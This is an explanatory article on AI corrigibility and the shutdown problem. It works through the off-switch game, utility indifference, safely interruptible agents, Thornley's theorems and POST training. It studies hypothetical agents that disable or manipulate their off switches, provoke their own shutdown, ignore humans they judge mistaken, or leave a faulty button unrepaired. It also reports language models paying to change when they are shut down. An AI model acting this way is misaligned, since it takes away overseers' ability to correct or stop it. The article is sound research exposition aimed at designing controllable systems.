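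Later in the thread, Russell wrote that the objection Omohundro and others had raised applies to any system that optimizes a fixed, known objective, and that one can see the problem without knowing how a future system will do this. LeCun answered that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. He said engineers trained systems in advance to optimize an objective, and the finished system carried out its task without regard to that objective. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who moderated much of the discussion, suggested that part of the disagreement might be about how much risk each side would accept. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right, but Russell would not be when everyone's existence was at risk.

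### The off-switch game

In a 2016 article, Russell had already proposed building machines without a fixed, known objective. Such a machine's only purpose would be to realize human values. It would start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them by observing people's choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this proposal into a game between a robot and a person that is simple enough to solve on paper.

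Imagine that a woman has sent her robot to make coffee at six in the morning. The grinder is loud, and the robot doesn't know how much she would mind it waking the household. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act, which here means grinding the beans without giving her a chance to stop it. This produces some utility *U* for her, which she knows and the robot doesn't.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
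3. It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth *U*, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

The robot scores whatever she scores, so the two have no conflict of interest. They differ only in what they know.

Suppose the robot thinks that grinding the beans is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts, its expected utility is

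$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2.$$

Switching itself off gives 0. If it waits, and she judges correctly, she lets it continue in the good case and stops it in the bad one:

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

So the robot waits and leaves the off switch working. It expects her to switch it off 40% of the time, but it has no reason to prevent this, because in those cases the coffee would do her more harm than good.

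Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any beliefs the robot might have, as long as the person always makes the choice that is better for her. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{\,P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\,\bigr\}.$$

The first quantity is the benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. In the example these are 6 and 8, so waiting gains 6. Neither quantity can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might also hurt.

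Waiting for her works only because her decision depends on what the coffee is worth to her. If she tossed a coin instead, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch that someone presses at random to a lightning strike, which carries no information about whether the robot's plan was good. The 2008 chess robot is in much the same position, because its operator's reasons for unplugging it, however good, don't change how many games it would win.

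A chess robot with Russell's kind of goal would behave differently from Omohundro's. Suppose it tries to do whatever its owner values and is 90% sure that each win is worth 1 to her. It thinks there is a 10% chance that she has come to hate the noise of the games, so that each win is worth −1. If it blocks the switch, giving up ten of its 1,000 wins, it expects 0.9 × 990 − 0.1 × 990 = 792. If it leaves the switch to her and she turns it off only if she hates the noise, it expects 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. It therefore leaves the switch to her, even though it plays chess as well as Omohundro's robot and also maximizes expected utility.

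Omohundro's argument therefore also assumes that the robot is certain about its goal. His robot's utility function is the number of games it wins, so the operator can't tell it anything new about what is worth doing. A robot trying to serve someone could also become certain of what that person wants, but rationality and intelligence don't require that certainty. The game is an exception to his claim rather than a refutation of it, because designers who build in the uncertainty have taken one of the special precautions he asked for.

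### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose the robot is certain that the coffee is worth 10, and the woman wrongly switches it off 10% of the time, perhaps because she is half asleep. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot acts without asking. A robot that is certain about her preferences gains nothing by waiting even if she never makes mistakes, and it does worse by waiting if she might make one.

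An uncertain robot tolerates much more human error. With the original odds and a 10% chance that the human errs in either direction, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6.

| What the robot believes | Her error rate | Act | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (60%) or −20 (40%) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| +10 (60%) or −20 (40%) | 10% | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| +10 for certain | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
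| +10 for certain | 10% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

In the uncertain case, she could be wrong as much as 43% of the time before the robot would prefer another option.

The original paper's analysis of human error assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both assumptions. They introduce the problem with a machine whose goal is to win a chess game, and cite Omohundro. Let *p* be the chance that the action is good, *g* its average benefit if it is good, and *h* its average harm if it is bad. Let *v* be the chance that the person vetoes a good action, and *m* the chance that she misses a bad one. Their calculation of the robot's options implies that it prefers acting to waiting whenever

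$$p\,v\,g > (1-p)(1-m)\,h.$$

The left side is the loss from her mistaken vetoes, and the right side is the loss her correct vetoes prevent. With the coffee numbers and a 10% error rate, the robot stops asking once it thinks the chance of the bad outcome is below one in nineteen. It can therefore ignore her when it is fairly confident but not certain.

Game theory assumes rational players, so Wängberg and colleagues treat a person who sometimes errs as a rational person who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. The later paper *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a reformulation of this sort as more rigorous than the original but artificial in its setting. The setting doesn't affect the comparison above, which needs only the probability of each kind of mistake.

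People sometimes want a robot to ignore a mistaken person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether a robot's willingness to ignore an erring human is a feature or a bug. It is clearly a feature in the toddler's car. But the same calculation would let the car ignore an adult it wrongly judged to be confused, even if she was trying to stop it because its sensors had failed.

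Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is safer to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose between. A coffee robot that asked its owner about every step would never disable its switch, but it would save her little or no work.

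Thorstad draws a more hopeful lesson from the off-switch work. He argues that a request to shut down is credible evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and that many agents would then prefer to stop. The inequality partly supports him. If the bad outcome were −10,000 instead of −20, the robot would defer to a person with a 10% error rate unless it put the chance of that outcome below about one in nine thousand. The larger the possible harm, the more human error the robot should tolerate, provided it gives the harm some probability.

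### Mishearing the answer, or not wanting one

Thorstad cites a critic of this approach, Neth (2025). *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* starts from Russell's example of a robot, Rob, considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, so booking it outright is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average.

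If Rob is more confident and puts the value of booking between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is only slightly better. Neth objects that Rob may misunderstand the answer, for example by hearing "no" when Alice said "yes". With these numbers, if Rob mishears more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book outright than to ask and obey what it hears.

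A robot that mishears 2% of answers might still ask, and then disobey. After hearing "no", Rob would calculate that Alice probably did say no, but that the hotel was still worth almost 3 to her on average, because her dislikes are mild and refusing by mistake would forgo a large benefit. So a robot can value information from people without deferring to them. Better microphones would help in the hotel case, but not when people express their preferences badly.

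Neth also doubts that the robot will always want information. The result that learning can't be expected to make a decision worse comes from a theorem that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1967. It assumes that the information is free, that the agent maximizes expected utility, and that it is certain it will revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability, called conditionalization. Neth gives reasons to question these assumptions:

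- People might want machines to be cautious and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Agents like that sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them.
- They might also want machines that don't assign precise probabilities when evidence is thin, and such machines can avoid information as well.
- Conditionalization is too demanding computationally for a machine to carry out exactly in every case. An advanced machine would know that its own updating could go wrong, so it couldn't be certain of following the rule.

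If an agent that maximizes expected utility has any doubt about its own updating, there is some situation in which it will turn down free information. The guarantee therefore fails, but this doesn't show how often such situations arise. A slight chance of misinterpreting the answer would hardly matter when waiting gains 6, as with the coffee, but it might matter when waiting gains 0.5, as with the second hotel.

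### A robot that has finished learning

The robot waits because it can still learn from the woman, so its reason to wait weakens as it learns. After years of making her coffee, it might put the chance of the bad outcome at one in a thousand. Acting is then worth 9.97, and waiting for someone who never makes mistakes is worth 9.99. If interrupting her lowers the value of waiting by a tenth of a point, the robot will act without asking.

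Russell's article offers a partial reply, that the machine "may never achieve complete certainty". Any remaining doubt gives the robot a reason to defer to a perfect judge when asking has no drawbacks, but with real people it stops deferring well before it is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot that knows exactly what its user wants may still know less than she does about the world. If only she knows that the milk has gone off, she has a good reason to stop the robot even though it has nothing left to learn about her tastes.

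However, differences in information don't always give the robot reason to defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot and the person see different things, and the robot sometimes does best to act without asking. If it sees only a garbled version of what she sees, it loses nothing by always deferring. But in one of the paper's examples, giving her more information makes the robot wait less. *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which a robot that learns human values will shut down properly. Two of them, which would often fail in real homes and offices, are that the person never requests shutdown when it isn't needed and that the robot knows everything she has observed.

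Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that their robot can learn about its goal only from the person at the switch. Suppose it could also learn her preferences from her diary. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 4.6 if she errs 10% of the time, but disabling the switch, reading the diary and then making the right choice itself would give the robot an expected value of 6. A robot that is still uncertain about her preferences could therefore have a reason to disable its switch, so that nobody can turn it off before it finishes learning.

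### Errors the robot cannot see

All of this assumes that the programmers described the robot's uncertainty correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if they didn't. The off-switch game is based on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a robot tries to maximize a reward that only the person knows.

Carey's robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which, and advises it. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. A robot with this error takes the risk whatever she says, because both values are better than 1. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, she loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is

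$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-50) = -1.05.$$

Letting her order the faulty robot to shut down doesn't help, since it sees no reason to obey. Yet it is uncertain in the way Russell recommends. It doesn't know which of two situations it is in and is willing to learn from her advice, but it doesn't consider the possibility of a sign error.

A subtler mistake than a wrong sign would be enough, such as the confusion of means with ends that Marklund and colleagues study. People often choose a step because of what it will lead to, but a common method of learning rewards from their choices can assign the value to the step itself. In the paper's example, the route to a valuable goal passes through a state with a penalty of 1 for each moment spent there. If the system wrongly gives that state a twentieth of the goal's value, it may stay there indefinitely. A coffee robot might likewise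 observe its owner going to the kitchen every morning and wrongly infer that she values being there.

One proposed safeguard has the robot obey every instruction for a trial period and check whether its model of the person predicts those instructions. If the model's predictions fail, the robot keeps obeying her indefinitely. Carey replies that a faulty model can pass this test. If the robot mistakes shutting down for some other action, it may appear to predict her instructions perfectly and still do the wrong thing when the trial ends.

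The theorems hold when the programmers make no mistakes, but an off switch is mostly needed when they have made some. Carey therefore calls the results "no substitute for a working shutdown button". In his example, a robot with a fixed rule to obey shutdown orders raises the average result to 0.9, because the person can ask for the safe option and then stop any robot that ignores her. This works only if the faulty robot can't bypass the button, and Carey shows that it will do so if it can. He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that would work despite large errors elsewhere and that the robot would have no incentive to remove. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

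## The agent with a shutdown button, and proofs about it

Carey wanted a shutdown mechanism that a robot would have no incentive to remove. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed one in 2010. He suggested adjusting the robot's utility function so that the robot would expect to do equally well whether or not someone switched it off.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a detonator ready to blow it up at the first sign that it has turned against people. This offers little protection, because a very intelligent AI could first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted the AI not to care whether the explosives went off. Such an AI might still turn against people, but it would most likely leave the explosives alone, since disarming them would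 only add steps that could go wrong.

The designers could simply give an explosion the same utility as a successful rebellion. But they would first have to know how much a rebellion was worth to the AI, and if they knew that, they could just make it worthless. Armstrong's method doesn't require this knowledge. He picks a chance event with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement, and wires the explosives to one of them. He then changes the utility of every future ω with that outcome to

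$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

Here *u* is the AI's original utility function, *U*(*E*<sub>1</sub>) is the average utility of the futures with the explosion, and *U*(*E*<sub>0</sub>) is the average utility of those without it. Both averages cover only futures that share the same history up to the measurement.

Suppose the chess robot expects 1,000 wins without the explosion and none with it. The formula adds 1,000 to every future with the explosion, so the robot expects 1,000 either way. If disarming the explosives meant ten fewer wins, the robot would expect only 990, so it leaves them armed. If the robot improves and comes to expect 1,200 wins, the correction rises to 1,200. Armstrong proved that until the measurement happens, such an agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion.

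He preferred a quantum measurement partly because its odds stay fixed. If the AI could work out beforehand that the explosion was certain, the formula would compare real futures with impossible ones and could divide zero by zero. He also warned that a self-improving AI might keep the correction each time it rewrote itself but raise the utility of rebelling in situations the correction doesn't cover.

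### Five conditions

Armstrong then helped turn the idea into a design problem in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite its default incentive to resist. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced the paper in *New paper* (2014), a few months before a workshop in Texas published it.

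"Corrigibility" (2015) repeats the claim from Omohundro's 2008 paper that an agent with almost any utility function has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown and to keep its goal. It adds that the agent would keep its goal even if it knew that its programmers had meant to give it a different one. Gallow's work on random desires gives some reason to doubt that almost any utility function creates these incentives. But the design problem arises for every goal that favours staying on, such as winning at chess.

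A corrigible agent must tolerate shutdown and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the failure, and it must preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it builds.

Soares and colleagues thought it unsatisfactory to penalize bad behavior, as the designers in the earlier example did when they subtracted 600 wins from the robot's utility for blocking its switch. A penalty for deception leaves the agent with an incentive to make its programmers believe something false, so it has a reason to search for ways of influencing them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They argued that nobody should build a machine that runs this search, even if the search fails. They compared penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

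They also rejected uncertainty about the goal as a general solution. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction, expecting to object if it does something alarming. The agent might be quite unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and be eager to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

They then narrowed the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. They didn't expect anyone to fit real agents with such buttons using their methods, but shutdown is a crude form of correction and simple enough to study mathematically. A solution would have to meet at least these conditions:

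1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

### When shutdown pays too little or too much

Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent sees which and takes a second action. The first action matters because it can change the chance of a press. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, *U<sub>N</sub>*, and another that rewards shutting down, *U<sub>S</sub>*. The simplest way to combine them is

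$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_S & \text{if somebody does.}\end{cases}$$

In the chess example, let *U<sub>N</sub>* count wins. The robot expects 1,000 wins if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that the operator will. It could disable the button for certain by giving up ten wins. Or it could behave so strangely that the chance of a press rises to 90%, which also means ten fewer wins if the operator doesn't press after all. Its choice depends on how much utility its designers give it for shutting down:

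| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | **990** | 99 |
| 1,000 | **1,000** | 990 | 999 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 990 | **1,899** |

The robot disables the button when shutdown is worth nothing, as Omohundro predicted, and tries to get its operator to press it when shutdown is worth 2,000. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general, for an agent that can give up some utility to make a press less or more likely. They point out that an agent that seeks shutdown may be very dangerous if it can't reach the button, because it might deliberately cause harm to convince people to press it.

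With these numbers, the robot avoids both faults, leaving the button alone, if shutdown is worth something in the narrow range between 980 and 1,002.5. If each trick makes it lose only one win instead of ten, the range shrinks to between 998 and 1,000.25. So the easier it is for an agent to manipulate its button, the more precisely its designers have to balance the two utilities.

Even a perfect balance may not last. A faster processor might raise the robot's expected wins to 1,200 while shutdown is still worth 1,000. Leaving the button alone would then be worth 1,100 and disabling it 1,190, so the robot would now resist even though its utility function had not changed.

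Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction that depends on the agent's first action *a*. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets *U<sub>S</sub>* + *f*(*a*), where

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

The first term adds what the agent expected to achieve if nobody pressed the button, and the second subtracts what it expected from shutting down. The correction therefore adds 1,000 if the designers originally valued shutdown at 0, and subtracts 1,000 if they valued it at 2,000. In both cases the robot expects 1,000 whether or not anyone presses the button, or 1,200 with the faster processor.

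The robot still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because the correction adds the same amount whatever the robot does afterward. If *U<sub>S</sub>* gives 0 for shutting down and −50 for playing on, the corrected values are 1,000 and 950, so shutting down is still better. Before the press, the robot acts exactly like an ordinary chess robot that is sure nobody will press the button. It won't give up even one win to change the chance of a press.

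### A button that nobody maintains

The same indifference means the robot won't give up one win to keep the button working. Suppose it notices a loose wire and would lose one win by stopping to fix it. It expects 999 if it fixes the wire, whether or not somebody presses the button, and 1,000 if it leaves the wire loose.

Designers might try to prevent this with an enormous penalty in *U<sub>S</sub>*. Suppose the robot is writing a helper program to play on other boards, and making the helper obey the button would reduce the robot's expected wins by one. The designers have set *U<sub>S</sub>* to minus a million if the helper keeps playing after a press. The correction compensates the robot for this penalty too by adding 1,001,000, so the robot expects 1,000 from a press with a disobedient helper and only 999 with an obedient one. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes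 control software for heavy machinery on a building site and would accept no inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command.

This violates the condition about successors, and the fault is hard to remove because the balancing itself causes it. Before the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly like one that cares only about its normal goal, so it has no reason to give up wins to maintain the button. An agent that does maintain its button must sometimes do a little worse at chess, and the paper doesn't settle how much worse. Giving the button absolute priority would also be a mistake, since the agent might use up all its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

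The other main fault is that the robot can have a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose it will get ten wins if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects five. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The corrected utility of a press equals what the robot expects if the button is not pressed, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads. A press after tails is therefore also worth ten wins, so the robot expects ten wins' worth of utility with the arm and builds it.

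Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". The arm doesn't make the coin more likely to land heads, but the robot acts as if it did. In a more realistic setting, a robot without access to its button might commit itself to destructive behavior whenever a tournament went badly, so that its operator would shut it down. It would also have a reason to stop people from shutting it down after good news. Armstrong's quantum measurement avoids the problem if the robot can't make the result depend on the coin. But a shutdown button is useful mainly because people can press it in response to what they see, so whether it is pressed has to depend on other events.

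They thought that an agent might avoid this fault by reasoning about what its actions cause instead of what they are evidence for. They were less hopeful about the maintenance problem. They also admitted that they had assumed a definition of shutting down. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it abandoned all its machines at once, but if it first had to take everything down safely, it might keep running for days. They concluded that no known solution met all five conditions.

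### Interrupting a machine while it learns

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) studies a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore averages about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in, even though the operator wanted the boxes carried in and shut it down only to protect it. A more capable learner might instead learn to disable the shutdown button.

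Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behavior. The robot follows a separate set of instructions, such as to stop or back away from a cliff, then returns to its work. They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as well as it would if it expected no further interruptions.

Whether a learner passes can depend on one term in its arithmetic. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a running estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less. After each step they move the estimate toward the reward *r* they just received plus the discounted value of the next situation *s*′:

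$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{actual}}).$$

Q-learning uses the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, which may be one the operator forced on it.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example where this matters. A robot can stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 per step, or work elsewhere for a reward of 1 per step. If it works, the operator may interrupt it, and it then gets no reward for that step. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, staying put is worth 1.8 in total and working undisturbed is worth 2. When the chance of interruption is at least one half, working is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa includes the interruptions in its estimates and learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still values the work at 2.

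Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, but that Sarsa becomes so with a small change, which is to update its estimate using an action the robot would have chosen for itself. They also prove a weaker result for an idealized agent that learns to behave well in any environment with computable, deterministic rules, but is too demanding for any real computer to run. The gap between this agent's performance and the best possible performance disappears only on average over time.

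They offered the ideal agent as a counterexample to the worry, which they attribute to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because it would lose reward. The example does show that great intelligence doesn't guarantee resistance. But in every safe case, the agent's estimates leave out the effect of being interrupted, so these cases don't meet the premise that Omohundro's robot can foresee how being switched off will affect its wins.

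Interruption also differs from permanent shutdown. An interrupted robot loses a few steps of reward and then goes back to work, whereas the chess robot loses every future win. The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume that the robot can get from any situation to any other and will keep trying every action, which a permanently switched-off robot cannot do.

The researchers didn't know whether all learning methods could easily be made safe, such as those that adjust behavior directly without estimating the value of each action. They also thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution. If the operator stops the robot every night at 2 a.m., it should finish or secure its work beforehand, but a robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to prepare.

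### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how much of the difficulty remains if one doesn't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduced the task to three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He then proved three theorems about agents that meet "some innocuous-seeming conditions". As Thorstad sets them out, the first theorem has six conditions:

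- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- Its preferences don't run in circles.
- It prefers a better chance of a result it likes more.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between results to which it is indifferent.
- It decides what to do now by predicting what it would do later.
- It cares about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself.

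According to the theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the future it expects without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers the future it expects after one.

The chess robot shows why. Suppose it prefers playing on to being off, without putting a number on either. The chance that the button is pressed is 50% if the robot leaves it alone and 10% if it tampers. The robot expects the same two possible futures either way, playing on or being off, so tampering only raises its chance of the one it prefers. The last condition rules out any dislike of tampering that might stop it. The argument doesn't use the 990 and 500 wins from the earlier arithmetic.

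An agent could avoid this problem if it had no preference between the two futures. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains why such indifference is hard to arrange. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, and the long life becomes slightly better, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. If the long life becomes slightly worse, the agent may seek shutdown. Thornley calls this a "knife edge". The robot with the faster processor stopped being indifferent when its expected wins rose from 1,000 to 1,200.

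Another theorem, as summarized in an abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*, is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. Suppose the robot wins 20 games a day and values each day's wins at 90% of the previous day's. Its whole future is then worth 200 wins, and it would give up almost 100 to remove a 50% risk of shutdown. At 99%, its future is worth 2,000 wins, and it would give up almost 1,000. Machines that carry out long projects presumably need to be patient, so designers can't avoid the problem by making them short-sighted without also making them less useful.

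### Preferences only between lives of equal length

The knife edge depends on a condition of the expected utility theorem, that the agent can compare any two options. The post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives a short argument that a well-behaved agent must violate this condition. We want the robot to give up nothing to cause or prevent a press, which looks like indifference, but to give up something to improve its play while it is running. If it were indifferent between being off and playing on, one extra win from playing on would make it willing to give up something to prevent the press. If it still refuses, it must have no preference between the two rather than be indifferent.

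Thornley uses ice cream to show that this is ordinary. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, which need different numbers. By "no preference" Thornley means only that the agent chooses at random between the two.

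He proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A chess robot of this kind prefers 20 wins to 10 if both lives end tonight, and 1,000 wins to 990 if both end in 50 days. It has no preference between 20 wins in a life that ends tonight and 1,000 in the longer one, and would still have none if the longer life offered a million.

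Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator will switch the robot off tonight, after 20 wins. Otherwise it will play for fifty days and win 1,000 games. It can reduce the risk to 1% by giving up ten wins today. Omohundro's robot gives them up because this raises its expected wins from 510 to about 980. A POST robot compares only lives of the same length. Giving up the wins would leave it with ten instead of 20 if it is switched off tonight, and 990 instead of 1,000 if it plays for fifty days, so it keeps them.

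Thornley argues that POST, together with a few other conditions, produces an agent that maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each length of life is. It behaves as if certain that it can't change its chance of shutdown. He considers this a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make agents that always do what people want or that reliably dislike resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't. POST doesn't restrict the agent's preferences among lives of equal length, so it should work even if the agent has a bad goal, such as making paper clips.

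The robot won't play worse chess to avoid shutdown, but if it could avoid shutdown without playing worse, it would have no preference against doing so and might do it by chance. The proposal therefore relies on resistance almost always making an agent at least slightly worse at its task. That seems plausible when resisting means disabling a guarded button, but less so when it takes only one sentence in a conversation.

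Omohundro's argument about vulnerabilities suggests another difficulty. Suppose the robot expects a long life with 50 wins. Somebody offers it a short life with five wins instead, and it may accept, since it has no preference between the two. Somebody then offers it a long life with 49 wins, and it may accept that too. It would then have a worse version of what it started with, much like the agent that burned fuel going round San Francisco Bay. A self-improving system might notice this weakness and complete its preferences to remove it.

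Thornley replies that the robot can instead make a plan and keep to it, for example by refusing any offer worse than one it has already given up. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because it makes the robot's choices depend on the past. Thornley thinks all that matters is whether developers can train machines to choose this way. His reply answers the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to waste, but it doesn't show that a machine that rewrites itself would pick his remedy over the other one.

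### Training in gridworlds

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that always choose the same action in the same situation, so Thornley had to find a way to reward random choice. His method gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a choice of how long to run before shutdown, and prevents it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Since the agent can't deliberately alternate between lengths, it does best by choosing at random.

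Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested this on simple agents in gridworlds, which are small boards of squares. The agent moves one square at a time, collecting coins before the game ends, and can make the game last longer by stepping on a button. The researchers measured the agents' neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each game length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The researchers found that the agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and called this initial evidence for the method.

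*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the training to larger neural networks and to language models. On gridworlds held back for testing, the specially trained networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than networks with ordinary training, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers also tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting where the models could pay to change when shutdown happened. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

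In the theory, that probability should be zero. Cullen and colleagues also report that paying was the models' most likely choice on more than half of prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterward. A trained model that always took its most likely choice would therefore almost never pay. But language models often choose at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a trained model that did this would still pay about a quarter of the time. The training clearly carries over to some extent, but the models don't yet behave like the agents in Thornley's proofs.

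### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts Thornley's first theorem as mathematics but thinks it leaves out an agent's preferences about what to do when asked, because nobody in the theorem asks the agent for anything. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but when he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to do so and does.

Thorstad argues that a request could change the outcome in two ways. The first is his earlier point that a request is evidence of danger. An agent that learned from the request that playing on might be disastrous could come to prefer being off, and the theorem then implies that it will try to cause its shutdown. Second, an agent that respects people's wishes might not care about tampering when nobody has made a request, but might object to tampering after somebody has asked it to stop. It would then violate the last of the six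 conditions, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

This is a good criticism of using the theorem to predict how real machines will behave, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, whose utility function gives no weight to requests. Thornley also argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike manipulating their buttons. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this dislike only if agents were otherwise inclined to ignore people. He adds that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, "but he will not eat me". They disagree mainly about what ordinary training already teaches, which the theorem can't settle.

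Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their jobs. If a chess robot could choose either 20 wins in one day or 1,000 in fifty days, a perfectly neutral one would choose at random and average 510 wins, while an ordinary robot would get 1,000. The neutral robot would still score full marks for usefulness, because that measure compares it only with the best robot of the same lifespan. The loss has no limit, since the robot would still choose at random if the longer life offered a million wins. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

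Thornley's 2025 paper, which predates this criticism, partly answers it. He holds that in actual use a POST agent's preferences would be complete, presumably because real actions seldom fix how long an agent will run, and so leave some chance of every length. Such an agent would play as well as it could at every length, without trying to change the odds, rather than choose at random between running for one day and running for fifty.

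Thorstad's objection still applies to that agent in a milder form. Suppose its battery will run out tonight unless it stops to charge, and stopping would mean one fewer win. If running out of power counts as shutdown, the robot won't charge, although its owner would gladly give up one win to gain another 980. The owner could charge it herself, but a robot that needs looking after is less useful. Whether that loss of usefulness is worth accepting depends on how likely other robots are to resist shutdown.

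### What the proofs added to the 2008 argument

Omohundro anticipated much of this. Soares and colleagues' condition about successors addresses his worry about proxy agents, and their objection to penalties resembles his complaint about whacking moles. But his phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" gives a designer no way to check whether a particular countermeasure works. The five conditions provide a test, and utility indifference fails it in ways that are hard to notice without doing the calculation.

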